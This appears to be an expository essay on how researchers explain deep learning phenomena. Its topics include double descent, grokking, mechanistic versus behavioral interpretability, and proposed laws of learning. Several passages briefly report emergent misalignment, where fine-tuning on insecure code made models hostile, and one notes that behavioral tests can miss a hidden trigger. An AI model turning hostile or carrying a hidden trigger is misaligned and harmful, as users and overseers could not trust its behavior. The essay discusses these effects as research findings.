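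But when a result fails these checks, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the conclusions pass or it reaches its revision limit. If each attempt had a 5% chance of passing by accident, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would do so is about 40%. Readers can't judge a discovery made this way without knowing how many versions failed before it.

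## Whether accounting for surprises explains the models

Even when a surprising result has held up under every control and replication, and researchers have an explanation that fits it, they may still understand little about the model that produced it. They disagree about what more they need. Some think explaining a single surprise is worth little unless it improves a broader theory. Others think researchers have to find the mechanism inside the model, and still others hope for general laws of learning like those of physics. These views lead to different judgments of the same explanations of double descent and grokking.

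### Edge cases and narrow hypotheses

Jeffares and van der Schaar call double descent and grokking edge cases, meaning phenomena that challenge researchers' intuitions but rarely appear in practical applications. Studies of how language models improve with size, for example, generally show no double descent. Their other main example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. It holds that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. Engineers could save a lot of computing if they knew which small network to train. But Frankle and Carbin found these small networks by training the large network first, removing many of its weights, and resetting the rest to their starting values. Attempts to skip that first step have had little success, and Frankle himself later said he didn't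 think people should be working on lottery tickets. By June 2025, the papers that introduced the three phenomena had 7,272 citations in total.

An explanation that covers only one phenomenon is of little use to engineers if that phenomenon causes them no trouble. Jeffares and van der Schaar therefore distinguish narrow hypotheses, which fit one phenomenon and have no reliable implications beyond it, from broad theories. A broad theory concerns general features of learning, such as how performance changes with model size, and researchers can test it against several phenomena. The distinction draws on Karl Popper, who objected to rescuing a theory from conflicting evidence by adding assumptions with no testable consequences.

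On this view, double descent was worth studying because it seemed to contradict the bias-variance tradeoff. Engineers rely on that tradeoff when they stop enlarging a model whose test error has begun to rise. If the error might fall again as the model grows, stopping could be a mistake.

### Counting primes

Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a narrow hypothesis to show how easy it is to produce one. They reran a double descent experiment and a grokking experiment, rounded every parameter to the nearest whole number, and counted the primes. In both experiments, the count tracked test performance, although it used no test labels. They then offered a mock explanation that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data lead training to favor prime weights.

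The real reason is that 0 and 1 are not prime, so a weight must be at least 1.5 to round to a prime. Suppose a network has 400,000 weights that follow a bell curve around zero. The table shows how many would round to a prime as the curve widens.

| Standard deviation of the weights | Weights that round to a prime |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 540 |
| 1 | about 26,600 |

In the grokking experiment, the weights started small and grew later in training, when test accuracy rose, so the number of primes rose too. In the double descent experiment, the larger networks also had more parameters to count.

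The prime theory can be tested, because if primes cause generalization, they should become more common whenever a network starts to generalize. But in Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights shrank as test accuracy rose, so the number of primes should have fallen, if anything. The theory fits the two experiments its inventors chose but would probably fail on this third one, which is a good reason to check what any explanation predicts outside its original setting.

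### A perfect but useless explanation

Accurate prediction isn't enough either. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that researchers already have a perfect explanation of everything a network does: the full calculation of its outputs and weight updates. This calculation predicts grokking exactly if carried out to the end, but it provides no general principle for understanding or improving other networks.

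The calculation is a bad explanation because it is as complicated as what it explains and applies to nothing else. One can accept this without accepting that explanations are valuable only if they have practical uses. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that the calculation is a weak explanation because it lacks practical utility, but that isn't quite right, since engineers perform the same calculation every time they use the network.

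Their replies to objections rely more on practical value. One objection is that curiosity alone drives some research. They answer that this is uncommon in deep learning, and cite a study of machine learning papers in which 96% appealed to performance and over half to real-world applications. The study shows what researchers say they value, but not that someone who simply wants to know why a network generalizes late is making a mistake.

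Another objection is that many researchers already study these phenomena for their broader implications. Jeffares and van der Schaar agree that some do, but say that typical papers don't follow the practices this would require, a claim they concede is subjective. At each of three major conferences in 2024, they counted between 108 and 149 accepted papers that mentioned double descent, grokking or lottery tickets, but the count doesn't show how many of those papers proposed narrow hypotheses.

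The most serious objection to choosing theories by their usefulness is that nobody can know in advance which ones will be useful. Those who favor this approach reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that researchers and funders make such estimates all the time. This is true, but their own examples suggest that the estimates may be poor. They observe that much of the practical value of this research came as a byproduct. For instance, Prieto and colleagues developed a more stable loss function while studying why small networks failed to grok. Someone who had dismissed grokking as impractical might have prevented that work.

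A hypothesis can be hard to classify when it first appears, as Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking was. They used it to predict ungrokking, so it was more than the kind of patch Popper criticized, but it had succeeded only in small networks on artificial tasks. Feng and colleagues later used similar reasoning to explain why fresh data worked better than repeated data in subliminal learning. An explanation that looks narrow may prove broader once other researchers try it elsewhere. Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge that placing an explanation between the two extremes is partly subjective.

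### What behavior can't show

Many of the surprises came from behavioral experiments. Creel argues that inputs and outputs alone are not a sufficient basis for explanation "on some leading accounts". The accounts she means hold that explaining something means identifying its parts and how they interact to produce it, which no one can do without seeing the parts. Her conclusion depends on these accounts, so it won't persuade someone who thinks a reliable generalization can explain a result without mentioning parts.

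*Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) makes a related argument about intelligence. The paper criticizes a 2023 study in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a wide range of new tasks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and law. They drew on psychological research to design the tasks and concluded that the model could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence.

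Grzankowski objects that a test can be good evidence about a child but poor evidence about a language model. When a child passes a reasoning test, psychologists have independent biological reasons to think the child's brain works much like an adult's. They have no such background knowledge about a language model, and they know it has trained on vast amounts of text that might contain the answers.

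The other worry is mimicry. Grzankowski recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without blinders, with and without a crowd, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answers. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, so he must have been responding to unintended cues. As Grzankowski admits, the investigators established this with better behavioral experiments and didn't need to examine the horse's brain.

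He therefore turns to cases that more testing might not expose. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. It would pass any conversational test just by looking up its answers. Such a machine is logically possible, but no real model is large enough to be one. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10^100 possible conversations of 100 words, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real model must therefore produce at least some replies in some other way, although it can still have memorized particular answers, as Qwen did with its math test.

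A thought experiment by Bender and Koller is harder to dismiss in this way. Two castaways on separate islands send each other telegraph messages, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually sends its own replies. The octopus can respond flexibly without a list of answers, yet it doesn't seem to know what "coconut" means. Grzankowski thinks that cognition requires a system to process symbols at least partly because of what they mean. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, he suggests that an internal state gains meaning when it reliably indicates something and learning gives it a role because it does. For example, a state in an animal's brain might indicate hanging fruit, and learning might connect that state to reaching for the fruit. Researchers have to look inside a language model to find out whether it has states like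 this.

### What behavior can show

Grzankowski's argument is about whether a model is intelligent, which may depend on how the model arrives at its answers. Other claims are about how training changes behavior. Betley and colleagues, for example, did not have to settle whether GPT-4o understood the insecure code to show that training on it made the model hostile.

Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline* proposes studying machines much as biologists study animal behavior, through observation and experiment and without necessarily appealing to internal mechanisms. People usually care most about what a model will do with a given input. If its internals are hard to understand but its behavior has useful regularities, researchers can study those directly, as psychologists and economists often do with people. One example is the reversal curse, in which a language model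 that learns from its training data that A is B often can't answer questions that require knowing that B is A. Researchers can establish this without identifying the neurons responsible, and learn something general about how models store facts.

Behavioral experiments can also provide limited explanations. Grzankowski cites James Woodward's view that a good scientific explanation shows why one outcome occurred rather than another. The security-class control for emergent misalignment does this. Since the code was the same, the difference between the requests explains why the two models behaved differently in the main tests, but not what changed inside them.

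Some researchers have moved toward behavioral work because internal analysis seemed to teach them too little. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) says he wants to answer high-level questions, such as what a model's goals and beliefs are. He cares how a network does modular addition only if the insights carry over to such questions, and he had found mechanistic work disappointing in that respect. Despite changing methods, he still wants to understand how AI systems think internally.

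Behavioral evidence is limited mainly because it covers only inputs that someone has tried, so researchers can miss a hidden trigger. A pattern that holds across thousands of answers can fail on the next one, and without some idea of the mechanism, researchers have little basis for choosing which inputs to test.

### Explaining a model by its parts

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the working parts of a trained network and explain how they produce its behavior. Kästner and Crook contrast it with using separate tools such as LIME to answer separate questions. Those tools can be useful, but their collected results don't show how the system works as a whole.

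One example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights important pixels could show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that responded to both images and written words. This explained the mistake and let researchers predict how CLIP would respond to other labels.

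In a more detailed example, Chris Olah and colleagues studied a group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. They generated the images that activated each neuron most strongly and sorted the neurons in the early layers into families. They then followed the connections back toward the input to see how simpler detectors contributed to the curve detectors. The group spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but its method is simple. Early neurons detect small edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves.

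The neurons might instead have responded only to certain curved objects. To check, the team showed them artificial curves with different colors and fills, and the responses hardly depended on either. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the explanation. The new network's responses closely resembled the original's. This is much better evidence than an appealing description of each neuron, because a serious mistake about how the parts fit together would probably have made the new network behave differently. Still, the explanation covers only the early layers of one network and doesn't show how that network recognizes a dog.

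### When a mechanistic explanation is valid

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for explanations in that field. An explanation must concern the model rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and be falsifiable. The explanation of why language models' outputs vary at temperature zero fails the first condition, because the cause was in how servers batched requests.

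They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. If $a_i(x)$ is the model's activation at layer $i$ for input $x$, and $s_i(x)$ is the value the explanation gives for that layer, then the explanation is faithful in this stronger sense to the extent that

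$$s_i(x)\approx a_i(x)\quad\text{for every layer } i \text{ and every relevant input } x$$

The rule "add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" correctly describes every answer of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network. The rule is shorter than any account of rotations and frequencies, but it doesn't describe how the network finds the answers. Likewise, the Clock algorithm matches a Pizza network's answers but not its intermediate steps.

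By this standard alone, however, the model's full computation scores highest, because its steps are the model's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this result by also requiring an explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand. They present their four conditions as requirements for an explanation to be mechanistic, and leave the question of what makes one such explanation better than another to later work. The table compares four explanations by the standards discussed so far.

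| Explanation | Does it work beyond the original case? | Do its steps match the network's? | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime weights | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Full computation | No | Exactly | No |
| Circuit efficiency | Yes, it predicted ungrokking | It describes no individual steps | Yes |
| Rotation algorithm | In some networks with the same task | Closely | Yes |

Circuit efficiency is the most contentious of these. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that Varma and colleagues' account can be seen as failing the requirement to refer to real things, because it relies on a hypothesized measure of efficiency. This seems too strict. Temperature is a real property of a gas, though not one of its parts, so explanations that mention it refer to something real. Varma and colleagues' measurements of memorizing networks are evidence that efficiency is a real property too. Their account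 may not count as mechanistic, but it predicted an effect that nobody had seen, which many detailed descriptions of circuits have not done.

### Objections to the search for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behavior because the research rests on a flawed assumption. Their article appeared two months after Google DeepMind said it was giving mechanistic interpretability lower priority. DeepMind's interpretability team describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how it moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems in AI safety, with measurable tasks to show whether a method helps. Nanda explains the same change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His earlier work on modular addition is one of the clearest successes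 of reverse-engineering, so he was not a skeptic from the start.

However, the team's change of direction may show only that looking for complete explanations is a slow way to solve urgent problems. It doesn't show that large models have no mechanisms people can understand. In response to worries about size, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers don't need to examine each of the 175 billion parameters in a model such as GPT-3, because the same patterns can occur many times in a network and an abstract description is often enough. They also think the effort can be worthwhile where a failure would be dangerous, because nobody can test a model on every possible input.

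How detailed an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee that the model is safe. Explanations also depend on what researchers assume. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that features correspond to directions in the activations and that few are active at once. The autoencoder could still produce a neat list of features for a model that works differently.

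A more basic problem would arise if models relied on concepts that no person could grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds instead that people can understand everything important for a model's behavior or, in a weaker version, most of it. They consider the weaker version necessary for the field to succeed but offer no argument that it is true. Kästner and Crook are more confident because scientists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar living things. But this is only modest support, since the record of these successes doesn't show how many features of nature people have failed to grasp.

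### From one model's mechanism to another's

Even a perfect account of one network would have limited value if the next network worked differently. Kästner and Crook expect some insights to transfer, partly because developers increasingly use similar designs. They also cite a principle from Cao and Yamins, which implies that systems that do complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways. This is intuitive because a hard task may have fewer good solutions than an easy one.

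If the principle is right, the variety of algorithms for modular addition is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. Modular addition is easy, and fewer solutions might be available to a network that has to translate between languages. But the same reasoning weakens the case for using small networks to learn about large ones, because the simple tasks that make a mechanism easy to find may also be the ones on which mechanisms vary most.

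In research on emergent misalignment, which used larger models, the misaligned versions of Olmo shared a design and original weights, but the one trained on insecure code had a different internal direction from the one trained on bad medical advice. Even these similarities, then, don't guarantee a common mechanism. Researchers can expect some findings to carry over to a new model, but they have to check each one. They can do this without repeating the whole analysis, for example by removing the corresponding direction in the new model and testing whether its behavior changes as predicted.

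The knowledge that transfers from one model to another may be fairly abstract. Someone who knows that InceptionV1 builds curves out of lines has a good idea of what to look for in another image classifier, but doesn't know which neurons to examine.

### Laws of learning

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Simon and colleagues think a future theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, could do something similar by describing how averages and other coarse quantities change during training. They see complexity, rather than lack of access, as the main obstacle, because researchers know the exact update rule and can measure every weight at every step.

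Their evidence comes from five kinds of research. Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions. Others become easier to analyze as the number of neurons or layers approaches infinity. Simple formulas relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings, which lets them choose those settings on a small model and use them on a large one. Finally, different networks often develop similar preferences and internal representations.

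A tiny network shows what an exact solution can offer. Suppose the correct answer is $s$ times the input, and the network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. What matters is the product of the weights, $u$, which training has to move to $s$. If the weights start out equal and positive, the inputs have a typical size of 1, and the steps are very small, then

$$u(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

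Here $u_0$ is the starting value of the product, and $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. With $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, the product barely changes at first. It reaches 10% of its target at $t=2.4$ and 90% at $t=4.6$. A network with a single weight would learn fastest at the beginning.

The formula also has consequences that someone watching the curve might miss. Starting from a product a thousand times smaller only doubles the time needed to get halfway, from about 3.5 to 6.9. With a stronger pattern, $s=2$, the product gets halfway at 1.9. A network made of several such pairs of weights would therefore learn strong patterns before weak ones, with a separate jump for each. The formula explains these jumps without assuming that one algorithm replaces another. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows how a few lines of mathematics can explain a surprising curve.

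### What general laws might leave out

A theory of averages may not explain the results that people most want to understand. A formula could predict a language model's loss very accurately without indicating whether fine-tuning the model on insecure code would make it hostile. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory should not try to describe everything, since a theory that did would be like a map as large as the world. They expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, as physics does with biology. This division is reasonable, but it means the general laws won't completely explain any particular model.

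Stein and Raidl's account of opacity suggests another objection, that training may be too complex to have such laws. Simon and colleagues' analogy with physics is a partial answer, since gases also have countless interacting parts and still obey simple laws. But a gas obeys the same laws whatever its history, whereas a network's behavior depends on its training data, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of real data has defied simple description.

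Proponents of learning mechanics also concede that theory still plays little part in everyday practice, and that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error. They reply that technology has often come before theory. Steam engines were in use before thermodynamics explained them, and the theory went on to explain much more than engines. This precedent shows that a good theory can come late, but it isn't evidence that every successful technology will get one, so the case for learning mechanics depends on whether the five kinds of research come together.

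The theory might explain little about the famous surprises. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic training. Grokking on a table of sums could be one of those cases. Jeffares and van der Schaar, by contrast, value edge cases because they can provide counterexamples to broad theories. But if supporters of a theory can dismiss any awkward result as a special case, no such result can count against it. Supporters would therefore need to say beforehand which networks the theory covers. Simon and colleagues do require a mature theory to have explicit limits.

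### Understanding a model and understanding with one

Scientists often use neural networks to learn about something else, such as a disease or a protein, and philosophers have debated whether this requires understanding the network. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's opacity is usually less of an obstacle than weak evidence connecting its patterns with the thing under study. A network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs can add to medical understanding because doctors already have strong evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer.

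Räz and Beisbart, in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that this works only for a weak kind of understanding. To explain a phenomenon with a network, scientists need to understand the network better than they currently do. Creel recounts a similar concern among physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, whose detector can keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that occur each second. Neural networks could help choose which to keep, but two physicists warned that such a classifier would probably offer little insight into new physics.

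Duede (2023), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that scientists can also use a network only to find a promising idea, then confirm the idea by other means. For example, a mathematician who notices a pattern with a network's help can prove it without understanding how the network works. The opacity does no harm in this case because the proof doesn't depend on the network.

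That solution isn't available when researchers want to explain the network itself. An independent proof about numbers leaves the network as opaque as before. Kästner and Crook see a connection in the other direction, since scientists who worked out the structure a network had learned might be able to rebuild it as a model they can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set aside explanations of a network's results, such as a diagnosis, and concentrate on explaining the network.

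Sullivan's argument is also relevant when researchers use one network to learn about another. A small transformer that adds numbers then has the same role as the skin cancer classifier, and a large language model is the thing under study. Nanda and colleagues understand the small network very well, but that can't make up for weak evidence that the large one works the same way. Many of these explanations rely on toy examples, and the connection between those examples and large models is usually the least certain part.
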